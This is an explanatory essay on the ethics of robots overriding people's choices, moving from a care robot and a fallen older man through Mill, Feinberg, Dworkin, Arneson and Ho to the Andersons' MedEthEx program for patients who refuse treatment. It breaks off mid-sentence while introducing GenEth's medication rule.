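# When may a robot override a person's choice? Autonomy, consent and override conditions in robot decision-making

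## What it means for a machine to override a choice

Many robots and vehicles can now interfere with their users' decisions. For example, a care robot can phone a relative its owner did not want phoned, and a car can brake while its driver is pressing the accelerator. A system overrides a person's choice when it prevents, replaces or cancels that choice against the person's present will. Engineers and philosophers disagree about when overrides are right, and some of that disagreement is about which acts count as overrides.

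An older man who lives alone falls in his kitchen. His care robot detects the fall and offers to call his family. The man, still on the floor, tells it not to.

Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, put a version of this case to 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The 123 participants were older people, relatives and friends who look after them, and paid carers. In the story, Louis is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, and he does not want his daughters-in-law hurrying over every time. But he once lay on the floor for several hours, developed a bladder infection and spent days in bed while his daughters-in-law took turns to stay with him. They now want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls.

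### What the robot can do with his choice

| Response | In the kitchen | Is it an override? |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | The robot calls nobody | No |
| Inform | It tells him how long he has been on the floor | No |
| Persuade | It gives him reasons to accept a call and asks again | Disputed |
| Delay | He asks it to pull him up, and it makes him wait while it checks for injury | Disputed |
| Refuse | He asks it to pull him up, and it declines | No, if he can manage without it; otherwise disputed |
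| Escalate | It calls his daughter-in-law | Yes, if he has told it not to |
| Block | It parks across the doorway so that he cannot crawl out | Yes |
| Replace | He asks for his chair, and it carries him to bed | Yes |

Blocking and replacing a person's choice are the clearest cases of override, and they worry critics most. The 2025 review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* quotes a 2012 warning by Sharkey and Sharkey that restraining people to keep them from harm could be "a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics".

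When the robot escalates by calling his daughter-in-law, it overrides his choice that nobody should know about the fall. This looks milder because the robot never touches him, and he can still refuse help when she arrives. If he had not said whether he wanted anyone to know, the same call would not override any choice.

When a robot refuses an instruction, the person is still free, in principle, to act without it. Draper and Sorell's participants saw a limit to this in another of the stories, about Marie, a 78-year-old woman with leg ulcers. Her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen for her drinks instead of having the robot bring them. Participants worried that she would become dehydrated if the robot kept refusing to fetch them. For someone with no other way to get water, a refusal works as a block. A long enough delay has the same effect. The man loses little if the robot takes a few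 seconds to check for a broken hip, but a pause that outlasts his chance to act takes the choice from him. In the kitchen case, the man's instruction is to do nothing, so the robot can refuse it only by acting.

People disagree more about persuasion. Draper and Sorell (2014), in *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, define persuasion as bringing about a willing change of attitude, and coercion as forcing someone to do or accept something against their wishes. They suggest that wearing a person down may count as coercion. They also doubt that a robot could genuinely persuade an older user, since it could only simulate a discussion. A robot running a current language model can answer objections one by one, which weakens the practical part of that doubt but adds to the worry about wearing people down.

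Some philosophers use a broader test. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts interference with a person's decision-making as paternalism, as well as interference with their liberty, so a robot that kept arguing with the man could wrong him even if he ended up doing as he liked. On the narrower definition of override, honest persuasion never qualifies, because the man either changes his mind or keeps his original choice. Designers can still limit how much a robot persuades. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives rules for a robot in a rehabilitation centre. When a patient does too few repetitions of an exercise, the robot encourages them. If it has already done so, it stops encouraging them and asks on a screen how they are and what they would like. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it tells them that the session is suspended.

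Some acts are hard to classify as overrides because nobody confronts the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she limits his liberty. Louis's daughters-in-law do something similar when they take away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame. Some participants accepted this because he could still get about, but it is still an override if he wants the sticks. Leaving the frame by his chair and the sticks in the hall would be a nudge, which changes how options appear without removing any.

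### Autonomy as authority and as ability

The word autonomy covers two things that come apart on the kitchen floor. One is authority, or whose decision it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), people who claim autonomy over some part of their lives are saying that nobody may exercise power there unless they authorise it. The other is ability, meaning what the person can in fact do. Authority does not bring ability with it: as the same entry notes, governing oneself does not guarantee a wider range of options. Agency is the usual word for the ability side, what a person is actually able to choose and bring about in a given situation. (Engineers also call a robot autonomous when it works without direct human control. That is autonomous operation, a different matter.)

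The man on the floor has full authority to decide for himself but very little ability to act. If the robot calls his daughter-in-law after he tells it not to, he may soon be up, warm and able to decide what to do with his evening. The call would then have increased his agency but still undermined his authority, because the robot made a decision that was his to make.

A robot can respect a person's authority completely and still weaken their abilities. A few of the focus-group participants expected that people whose robots fetch whatever they ask for would lose the ability to fetch and carry for themselves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes this kind of loss as a gradual reduction in a person's capacity, opportunity or motivation to decide and act. It adds that robots in dementia care, education and rehabilitation may put the needs they infer ahead of the preferences people state,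 which also reduces people's authority.

A definition that mentions only authority gives odd results. The review *Evidence and User Considerations of Home Health Monitoring for Older Adults* cites a definition under which technology for elderly care must not interfere with the will of the person it serves. A robot would meet this definition even if it left Louis on a cold floor for hours because he had told it to.

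The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the argument that restricting someone's autonomy for a short time sometimes advances it over the long run. Draper and Sorell's 2014 framework uses the term "autonomy-promoting paternalism" for forceful intervention meant to get people to make their own choices. The argument has some weight where the gain in ability is large and likely. But the loss of authority is still a violation, and a designer who relies on the argument has to show the gain rather than assume it.

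Frailty does not reduce a person's authority either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from ideal autonomy, which few people, if any, reach. The man needs only basic autonomy to have a claim against interference.

### Capacity, consent and whose good

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it arises. A man who can say where he is, what hurts and what might happen if he stays there has the capacity to refuse a call for help, but he may no longer have it three hours later, when the cold has confused him. Draper and Sorell's participants gave a person's wishes more weight the more capacity that person had.

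Consent is permission from someone with the capacity to decide, and it makes permissible an act that would otherwise be wrong. If a man consents, a robot may phone his daughter-in-law and tell her things about his body that she would otherwise have no right to know. Saying "yes" to a robot's question shows assent, but it may not be consent if he did not understand what he was agreeing to.

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good, as when the robot calls for help because the man may be hurt. Soft paternalists accept this only when the choice is involuntary or uninformed, while hard paternalists sometimes accept it even when the choice is voluntary and informed. Protecting other people is a different reason to override a choice. If the man's pan has set fire to the curtains in a block of flats, the robot can call the fire brigade to protect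 the neighbours, whatever he wants for himself.

Real cases mix concern for the person with concern for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts an act as paternalistic only if concern for the person is the sole reason for it, but questions whether this is too strict. Louis's daughters-in-law care about his health, and they also nursed him last time. One paid carer in the focus groups would have told him that he was "not the only person involved in this".

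"Without consent" is also broader than "against someone's will". An unconscious man has neither agreed nor objected. A robot that calls an ambulance for him acts without his consent but doesn't override a choice, because he has no present will for it to go against.

### Eight questions to ask of any override

Eight fields describe an override rule in enough detail to compare a care robot's rule with a car's. The answers below assume that the robot in the kitchen is the prototype in *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026), which is built on a four-legged Unitree Go1. When its camera or microphone picks up signs of an emergency, the robot asks "Are you okay?" and waits up to 60 seconds. The episode ends if the person says "Okay", but if they don't answer, the robot sounds an alarm and can message their contacts.

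| Field | The man on the kitchen floor |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The camera registers a sudden drop of his body |
| Whose interest it protects | His health, and to a lesser degree the time of the relatives who would nurse him |
| Capacity and consent | He answers clearly, which suggests capacity, and he refuses |
| Strength of evidence | Strong that he fell, weak on whether he is hurt |
| Severity and reversibility of the harm | Anything from a bruise to death; the danger grows the longer he lies there, while an unwanted visit costs him some privacy and dignity |
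| Mildness of the means | The robot can wait, ask again and call someone he would choose before it tries an ambulance |
| Who can countermand | He can, by saying "okay" before the time runs out |
| What the system records | Evidence, risk scores, his commands, changes of deadline and alerts, all with times |

This design has a gap in how it handles consent. The speech system recognises four commands: "help", "okay", "stop" and "reset". If a man says "don't call anyone", the alarm still sounds when the minute is up. Explaining himself could make things worse, because "I fell" counts as a distress phrase and adds 0.50 to the risk score. The fall has already added 0.55, so the total passes the top threshold of 0.90 and the robot allows 20 seconds from that point. He therefore has to say "okay" whether he means that he is unhurt or that he may be hurt but wants to be left alone. Since the prototype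 stores no audio, the log would not record a refusal in any other words.

The evidence behind the rule is thin in another way. The prototype passed all 105 automated trials and behaved as intended in 25 staged ones, in which a single researcher acted every part. Those trials confirm the timing and logic but do not measure false positives, cases in which the system detects a ground for override that is not there. Meng and colleagues expect some false positives. A person dozing in a chair would cause the system to ask its question, and if the person slept through it, the system would raise the alarm.

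Who should be able to countermand is the most contested of the eight. In the prototype, once the alarm has started, "stop" halts the robot's legs but not its alerts, and cancelling the emergency takes two "reset" commands within ten seconds. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, would give the person more say. They argue that users who have the authority and accept liability should be able to override a machine's refusal when it protects only themselves, but not when it protects people nearby, who cannot consent to the risk in the same way. This is not quite consistent with an earlier passage in the paper, where they deny the user any override if obeying would cause direct, serious harm to the user or someone else. Their argument is about refusals, but if it also applies to phone calls, the man could cancel the call.

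The prevailing view in every focus group was that a robot should call for help after a fall, even against the older person's wishes. In their view, Louis, the older person in the story they discussed, could decide within narrow limits how long the robot waited and could choose whom it called, but he could not switch the alerts off. The participants otherwise tended to put autonomy first. However, they were responding to a story in which Louis had already come to harm on the floor, and the study was qualitative, so it did not measure how many people held each view. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older participants rated having control over the robot, and being able to switch it off, higher than caregivers did.

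The two positions are closer in practice than they look. Louis gets up from most of his falls, so a robot that raises the alert only when he stays down would respect most of his refusals. The hard case is a man who is still on the floor after the wait, speaks coherently and refuses again.

Designers have three main ways of turning answers like these into a rule. With weights, the system adds up scores and acts when the total passes a threshold, as the robot dog does. With ordered rules and exceptions, it follows a normal response unless a listed condition, called a defeater, cancels or changes it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a home robot's response to a fall. With fixed limits, some acts are not open to weighing, as in a design that Slavkovik and colleagues describe,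 where the machine always refuses commands from a predefined set. One system can combine these methods. The robot dog uses weights to decide how long to wait, and a fixed limit then lets new evidence shorten the wait but lets nothing lengthen it.

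## Mill's unsafe bridge: the arguments for and against paternalism

Philosophers who ask when one person may stop another for their own good usually start with a man walking towards a bridge that someone else knows to be unsafe. The case comes from the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill's defence of the harm principle, under which society may use power over a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. The case seems to conflict with that principle because only the man is in danger, yet almost anyone who saw him would grab his arm.

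Mill thinks they would be right to. Liberty, he argues, consists in doing what one desires, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river", so turning him back does not really infringe his liberty. (Nor does harm to others always justify force. The winner of a competitive examination harms the losers, and Mill thinks society should leave that alone.)

### Mill's conditions as an override rule

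Mill allows force only under narrow conditions. Someone has already established that the bridge is unsafe, and there is no time to warn the man. Mill also presumes that he does not know, since hardly anyone wants to fall into a river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill allows a warning and nothing more, because only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Children, the delirious and people too excited or absorbed to reflect are exceptions. For a robot posted at the bridge, this comes to five instructions:

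1. Hold a person back if the bridge is known to be unsafe, they are about to step on to it, a warning would come too late, and nothing suggests that they know.
2. Warn them as soon as they can listen.
3. If they understand the warning and still want to cross, let go.
4. If the bridge might hold, warn them and use no force.
5. If the person is a child, or is too delirious, excited or absorbed to think, keep them off the bridge even after a warning.

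The instruction to let go comes from Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, as Mill does not spell it out. In Feinberg's reading of the passage in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, the man may want to fall, or to risk falling for some other purpose. If he still wants to go on after hearing the warning, that is his business alone. The person who grabbed him was still right to do so, because most people do not want to run such risks.

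A designer would have to fill several gaps before a robot could follow Mill's instructions. No sensor gives certainty, so the designer would have to replace "known to be unsafe" with a probability of collapse, and Mill doesn't give one. He also doesn't say what to do when the bridge might hold and there is no time to warn the man. Taken literally, his passage implies letting the man cross. Feinberg would allow stopping him briefly, because he accepts temporary force when it is the only way to find out whether a choice is voluntary.

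Whether a warning is possible depends on who gives it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Mill's example, the man about to cross the bridge speaks only Japanese, and a passer-by who cannot explain the danger may hold him back to find out whether he knows about it. A robot that speaks Japanese could warn him, so the language barrier would not justify its using force.

The exception for people who cannot reflect is a defeater, meaning it cancels the instruction to let the person go. But impairment justifies stopping someone only if there is also a danger. Feinberg sees no reason to stop a child or a drunk person from walking home along a perfectly safe road.

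### The man who has read the warning sign

Suppose now that the man understands that the bridge may collapse and wants to cross anyway. He may be hurrying to catch the last bus, enjoy the danger, or want to die. A soft paternalist would let him cross once it is clear that the choice is his own, but a hard paternalist would sometimes still hold him back.

Gerald Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* separates two kinds of reasons Mill gives for letting the man cross. The first kind concerns results. People know their own circumstances better than anyone else does and care more about them, so outsiders who interfere usually get it wrong. Dworkin replies that this supports a presumption against interference but not an absolute ban, because outsiders may sometimes be right. A machine that had measured the planks and had information about the man's plans would weaken that presumption. The second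 kind does not depend on results. Mill holds that choosing for oneself is part of being a person, so a man's way of living has value because it is his own, even when he chooses badly.

Mill's view of slavery is hard to reconcile with this argument. He would not let a man sell himself as a slave, because the man would give up all future use of his freedom in a single act. Drowning would end the man's choices just as completely. Mill admits that his reasons apply far beyond slavery, but holds that the necessities of life limit them. Dworkin draws a narrow principle from the example, that paternalism is acceptable when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person himself. A defender of Mill could answer that the man hurrying for his bus is not giving up his freedom, since he expects to have it on the other side, but this answer does not apply to the man who wants to die.

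Feinberg justifies soft paternalism differently. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows the relevant facts and acts under no pressure or compulsion. Misinformation, excitement, alcohol, immaturity and neurosis make it less voluntary. Someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, thinking it is salt, has not chosen to eat arsenic. In Feinberg's view, an involuntary choice is as alien to a person as somebody else's choice, so stopping it does not override his will.

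A voluntary choice can still be a foolish one, and Feinberg keeps the two questions apart. He lists five things that a person should weigh before taking a risk. Applied to the man running for his bus, they show how much an observer can know:

| What he should weigh | At the bridge | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the harm is | The chance that the planks give way | An engineer, or a machine with the right sensors |
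| How serious it would be | A fall into deep, cold water | Largely the same observers |
| How likely the risk is to achieve his goal | Whether he would catch the bus | Anyone with a watch and a timetable |
| How much the goal matters | What catching the bus is worth to him | The man himself |
| Whether there is a safer way | A sound bridge a mile upstream | Anyone with a map |

Feinberg calls how much the goal matters to the person the intimately personal factor, and because of it an outsider with perfect measurements can still misjudge the choice. A manifestly unreasonable risk is still evidence that the choice may not be voluntary. If a policeman sees a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe, he may stop him by force on the presumption that nobody in his right mind would do it. But the presumption must be open to rebuttal, so a tribunal should then look at the evidence and decide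 whether the choice is the man's own, not whether it is wise. The procedure should be stricter when the presumption is stronger.

Feinberg also considers what a patient might say to a doctor who refuses him a harmful drug, and the same answers apply to the bridge. If the man insists that the planks are sound, he is wrong about a fact, and holding him protects him from his ignorance. If he says he wants to be hurt, the choice is odd enough to justify holding him until an independent panel is satisfied that he means it. If he says the crossing is worth the risk, Feinberg would let him cross, unless the gain is so small and the harm so terrible that something else must be wrong.

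In a later book, *Harm to Self*, Feinberg turned this into a sliding scale. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005) explains that a choice need only be "voluntary enough", and that the level required rises with the size and irreversibility of the harm. A robot could accept a hurried "I know" if the bridge crossed a shallow stream, but if it crossed a gorge, the robot would need better evidence that the man was sober, calm and properly informed. A designer could easily abuse this scale by setting the standard for fatal risks so high that nobody met it. The robot would then be practising hard paternalism, even if the designer called it soft. Arneson similarly warns that too high a standard trivialises the soft paternalist's position.

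Arneson's main counterexample is the Pouting Young Adult, who decides to kill himself because someone else got the job he wanted, his partner left him, or someone else adopted the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter. He is not ill or deceived, and he knows that he would get over it. On Feinberg's principles, he has a right to die, and it would be wrong to stop him by force. Arneson thinks a theory that implies this is badly flawed. In his view, a human life is a valuable opportunity, and people have a duty not to throw it away for frivolous reasons. The duty weakens as the opportunity diminishes, so a dying patient in pain that no drug can relieve may end his life.

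*Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005) grants that this fits most people's intuitions about such cases, but objects that it needs an "ideal-regarding" idea of a person's interests, one that measures them against an ideal the person may not hold. Arneson also has to stipulate that the young man's choice is voluntary, which nobody who met him on a real bridge could know. Feinberg presumes that a wish to die is not voluntary until someone shows otherwise, so he too would hold the young man at first. He and Arneson disagree about what should happen after a proper assessment, so a robot that can only hold the young man and call for help would do the same thing on either view.

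Arneson also makes the opposite objection to Feinberg, that his test can allow too much interference. A man might race his car down a foggy road on impulse and like being that sort of person. His choice is hasty, so it scores low for voluntariness, yet it is plainly his own. Countries may run their own affairs badly without losing the right to run them, and Arneson asks why people should be different. Someone who took this view seriously might object even to grabbing the man who has not read the sign. Most people would find that hard to accept, and a short stop is only a small burden on the impulsive man, because he can confirm when calm that this is how he wants to live.

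Arneson's most important argument for assistive machines is that sensible paternalism has the most to offer people who, through no fault of their own, are worse than others at making decisions. These people also tend to be worse off already. Arneson calls antipaternalism "an ideology of the good choosers". This is a reason against leaving people alone, but it only supports interference that does improve their lives.

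### What rational people would agree to

Dworkin thinks consent is the only acceptable way to determine when paternalism is justified, even though the people concerned have usually not given it. The exception is someone who consents in advance, as Odysseus did when he told his crew to ignore his later orders to untie him. For other cases, Dworkin asks what fully rational people would agree to. They would know that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or confused, and he thinks they would take out "social insurance policies" by allowing others to restrain them under certain conditions.

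Dworkin expects rational people to accept protection from decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse, decisions made under extreme pressure, and dangers they do not fully understand. A man who comes to the bridge to die probably meets more than one of these conditions. Even so, Dworkin sees no reason for rational people to accept an absolute ban on suicide, though he thinks they would accept an enforced waiting period. He imagines a board, made up of a psychologist and a member chosen by the applicant, that would have to meet the applicant but could not refuse permission.

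Dworkin goes further than Feinberg on seat belts. He describes a driver who knows the statistics but says that the nuisance of fastening a belt outweighs the danger. If the driver otherwise has ordinary plans and values, Dworkin is inclined to call this weighing irrational, since after a serious accident the driver would admit that the nuisance had not been so bad. But a critic could say the same of a mountaineer, and Dworkin himself recognizes that a dispute about what is rational may really be a dispute about values.

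He answers by asking what the restriction takes away. A seat belt leaves driving as it was, while a ban on climbing takes away the whole activity and perhaps part of a person's idea of who he is. By this test, a robot that sends the man to the sound bridge upstream only makes him miss a bus and wait an hour. But if he crosses dangerous bridges because he loves doing it, the robot takes away the activity he came for.

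Another way to avoid imposing values on people is to correct them only by their own standards. *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes mistakes judged by a person's own evaluative outlook from mistakes judged by something wholly outside it. The bus passenger who would rather be late than drown, but has misjudged how rotten the planks are, is wrong by his own standards. But the paper includes a person's "true" or "ideal" self in that outlook, so an observer could invent a self that fits the observer's own preferences. Dworkin is wary of this kind of move and sees nothing to gain from telling people that they really want an interference they object to.

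He also asks for safeguards, which are easier to build into a system than a theory of rationality. The authorities must show, to a high standard of proof, what harm they expect and how probable it is: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". If they can achieve the same end without restricting anyone, they must do that, even at great expense. A town that could mend the bridge should therefore do so instead of posting a robot there to seize people.

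### Predictable mistakes

Psychological research has given paternalists an argument that Mill did not face. Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2012), argues that people so often choose irrationally that they defeat their own goals, and that government would often serve those goals better by preventing such choices. In *Why Paternalism Is Justified* (2013), she cites research by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in how people judge information and choose means to their ends. She concludes that people need to help one another decide, even when that means coercion. On this view, reading the sign may not be enough, because the man may know that one crossing in fifty ends in a fall and still have no real sense of the danger.

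The best counterexample is a man who is making no mistake, such as a structural engineer who has inspected the planks, worked out the odds and decided that the crossing is worth it. Findings about people in general are weak evidence about him. Mill foresaw this difficulty when he wrote that interference has to rest on general presumptions, which are as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases even when they are right. Conly can reply that she is mainly defending laws. A law has to treat people alike, and it may be worth having if most of the people it binds would otherwise make the mistake. This reply is weaker for a robot at the bridge, because the robot can ask the man what he knows.

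Conly accepts that people who make rules have biases too. She argues that because everyone shares these weaknesses, they give no group a right to rule over others, and she wants a democratically elected government to decide. That is reasonable for a seat-belt law, but it doesn't support letting a manufacturer set its own thresholds for overruling customers.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein draw a milder conclusion from the same research. They would use nudges to steer people towards their own goals, which they call libertarian paternalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Employers have raised savings rates by enrolling staff in a pension automatically and letting them opt out. Road engineers have painted lane lines closer together before a sharp bend to make drivers feel they are going faster, so that they slow down. A town could lay its footpath to the sound bridge,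 so that anyone who wanted the rotten one would have to turn off the path.

This would help people who were not paying attention, and the engineer could still cross. But it cannot replace grabbing a man who is one step from a collapse he knows nothing about. Some nudges also work only because people don't notice them. In one experiment, a picture of eyes above an office coffee machine increased payments, although most of the workers questioned had not noticed it or had not connected it with paying. Critics object that this bypasses people's reasoning. Sunstein answers that officials should not hide what they are doing, and some evidence suggests that nudges can still work when disclosed. In a study of end-of-life care, a default still influenced people's choices when researchers told them that it had been chosen because defaults usually work. Some nudges would stop working if disclosed, and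 a designer could treat that as a reason to drop them.

### The insult of being overruled

Some philosophers think that arguments about harm and error miss what is wrong with paternalism. Seana Shiffrin, in a 2000 essay on paternalism and contract law, describes the paternalist as someone who substitutes her own judgement for another person's, on a matter that is his to control, because she thinks hers is better. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), similarly argues that paternalism is wrong because it rests on a negative judgement about someone's ability to run his own life, which denies him the standing of an equal. This explains why people resent interference that does them good. It also distinguishes the two bridge cases. Grabbing the man before he has read the sign assumes only that he lacks a piece of information, which is no insult, but holding him back after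 he has read it implies that he cannot be trusted with his own life.

The view that paternalism insults people by taking a low opinion of their judgement has trouble with people who share that opinion. Dworkin admits that he does not fasten his own seat belt, that this is not rational, and that he knows the risks without really feeling them. A law that made him buckle up would act on a judgement he has already made about himself, and it is hard to see how that would insult him. Shiffrin and Quong could answer that admitting a weakness does not give someone else the right to decide. A friend who agrees that Dworkin is careless may still owe it to him to ask before stepping in.

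Conly's point about shared weaknesses offers a different reply, since a law based on the assumption that everyone is fallible ranks nobody above anybody else. But that reply does not cover a robot that assesses each person at the bridge and holds back only some of them, because its makers have built in a judgement about particular people. If it held back everyone over 80, however fit or well informed, an 82-year-old would have good reason to feel insulted by the people who wrote the rule.

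### Whether it matters that the intervener is a machine

Ho argues in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* that it should matter whether a person or a robot stands at the bridge, though it has made little difference in the discussion so far. He considers robots that work without supervision and follow moral rules as well as people do, but have no consciousness, feelings or will. He argues against what he calls the equivalence thesis, that a human and a robot in the same situation have the same moral reasons for and against acting.

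Ho starts from the familiar idea that some reasons belong to particular people. A mother may make her obese seven-year-old lose weight because she is his mother, but his doctor may not. Ho believes that people have a weaker reason of this kind towards one another simply because they are human, which he calls a human-relative reason. The idea comes from P. F. Strawson, who argued in "Freedom and Resentment" that people expect goodwill from one another by default, and respond to its presence or absence with gratitude, resentment and forgiveness. Ho thinks these relationships give people reasons to act. If a stranger falls on the stairs, a passer-by has reason to show concern and offer a hand, even after the stranger says she can manage. A robot with no will or feelings is not part of such relationships, so it lacks this reason.

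Ho's main case is Tom, who is seriously ill, in great pain and determined to kill himself. In one version robots stop him, and in the other a passer-by, Rachel, tries to talk him out of it and then stops him. Ho supposes that both interventions are justified but finds Rachel's less awful. She acts out of care, and if Tom resents her, his anger has a proper target. A person who interferes can also apologise and be forgiven, whereas anger at a robot is pointless. Ho finds the same frustration in the film *I, Robot*, where a drowning detective keeps telling a robot to save a girl, but it saves him instead because his chance of survival is 45% and hers is 11%.

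A second argument draws on T. M. Scanlon's account of blame, in which blaming someone means holding that what he did has damaged one's relationship with him. A stranger who scolds a husband for arguing with his wife about an expensive purchase is meddling, because the argument has nothing to do with her. If the couple shout in a shopping centre, she may fairly complain, since they are showing disrespect to everyone around them. Ho argues that a robot would be meddling even then, because it is not a person and so cannot be disrespected. This is plausible, but it restricts what a robot may say more than what it may do. The robot at the bridge can still tell the man that the planks are rotten without blaming him.

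The argument from Strawson gives only weak support to a human who uses force. Ho concedes that after the woman on the stairs has refused help, pulling her up would be less appropriate than expressing concern and asking again, so his example favours a human who persuades. Rachel's feelings also count against her. If Shiffrin and Quong are right, part of what wrongs Tom is that someone has judged him unfit to decide. Rachel may make that judgement, while a robot without a mind cannot, although its designers can.

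A natural objection is that robots carry out the wishes of people who do care. Ho answers with the example of a father who buys an excellent robot to bring up his daughter. She may reasonably feel that he does not love her enough, however well the robot behaves. But a father owes his child his company in a way that a town does not owe the people who cross its bridges. Nobody thinks less of a council for putting up a railing instead of employing someone to watch over them.

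Ho does not claim that human-relative reasons always win, and a robot's greater strength, speed or ability to survive the rescue can outweigh them. Where a guard and a robot could both reach the man who has read the sign, Ho's argument is a modest reason to send the guard. The argument matters least for the man who has not read the sign, because Mill's ground for stopping him is that he does not want to fall, which is equally true whether a guard or a robot stops him.

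Mill's passer-by makes one decision about one man, whereas a manufacturer that sets a robot's override threshold decides in advance for everyone who will ever meet the machine. If the threshold is wrong, the robot will repeat the mistake in every similar case. The manufacturer is therefore more like a legislator than a bystander, and should have to meet the burden of proof that Dworkin places on lawmakers.

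## A patient refuses medication: weighing autonomy against harm

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have tried to derive override thresholds from cases on which ethicists already agree, so that manufacturers do not have to invent their own. They began with patients who refuse treatment. Their program MedEthEx advises a doctor or nurse on whether to accept the refusal. A later system, EthEl, reminds people to take their medicine and decides when to report that they have not taken it. The Andersons ran a prototype on Nao, a humanoid robot.

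*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an earlier program, Jeremy, which followed a simpler theory, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. It scored each person's pleasure or displeasure from 2 to −2, multiplied the score by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and recommended the action with the highest total. A problem with this method is that it can justify killing one person to save five.

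The Andersons turned instead to W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Ross left people to settle conflicts by intuition, but the Andersons thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They wanted a program to supply a procedure for settling these conflicts. For medical cases, they used three duties from a standard text by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy.

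### Scoring a refusal

MedEthEx deals with a competent adult who has turned down a recommended treatment. The doctor can accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a whole-number score for each duty. On harm, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably let severe harm happen. The scale for benefit works the same way, with quality of life in place of harm.

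Autonomy has only three possible scores. Trying again gets −1. Accepting the refusal gets +2 if the doctor believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if not. To be fully autonomous, a patient must understand the likely consequences of refusing. They must also be reasonably free of outside pressures, such as lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain, irrational fears or the effects of drugs.

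Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases, taking the right answers from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. The table below lists scores in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. Its last column gives the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right answer | Difference |
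|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, on long-standing religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| A medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
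| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

No set of fixed weights could produce these answers. In the chemotherapy case, two points of harm and two of benefit outweigh two points of autonomy. With fixed weights, four points of harm and four of benefit should then outweigh four points of autonomy, but in the antibiotic case three points of autonomy outweigh them.

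The Andersons therefore used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that finds logical rules to fit examples marked true or false. Each case supplies a true example (the right action is preferable to the wrong one) and, with the two actions swapped, a false one. The program looks for rules that cover all the true examples and none of the false ones. From these four cases it learned that one action is preferable to another if any of the following holds:

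- The autonomy difference is at least 3.
- The harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference at least −3 and the autonomy difference at least −1.
- The harm difference is at least 1 and the autonomy difference at least −2.
- The benefit difference is at least 3 and the autonomy difference at least −2.

A doctor should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The threshold is a difference of 1 for harm and 3 for benefit, which fits Ross's view that harming people is worse than failing to help them.

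The rule gives a decision for each of the 18 combinations of three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The doctor accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals. Of the other nine, the doctor accepts only the two in which treatment would prevent no harm and bring little or no benefit.

This is a strict form of soft paternalism. If a patient's refusal is fully autonomous, the doctor may not even try again to persuade them, however much harm is at stake. Mill would have allowed another attempt at persuasion, as he allowed warning someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. The rule is this strict because of the antibiotic case. Training on the judgments of ethicists who thought the doctor should try once more to save the patient's life would have produced a different rule.

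### From an adviser to a robot

MedEthEx leaves the decision to a human, but a reminder robot has to act. The Andersons' 2010 Scientific American article *Robot Be Good* describes how the robot Nao could find a patient, bring the medicine, talk to them and e-mail an overseer, usually a doctor. The overseer first tells the robot when the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how many hours it would take for that harm to happen and for that good to be lost. The robot updates its scores as time passes. It reminds the patient once that becomes preferable to keeping quiet, and notifies the overseer once that becomes preferable to accepting the refusal.

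The Andersons later built GenEth, a program that helps an ethicist produce rules of this kind for any subject. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the rule it learned for medication. Harm and autonomy run from −1 to +1 and benefit from −2 to +2. Notifying is preferable to not notifying if any of these holds:

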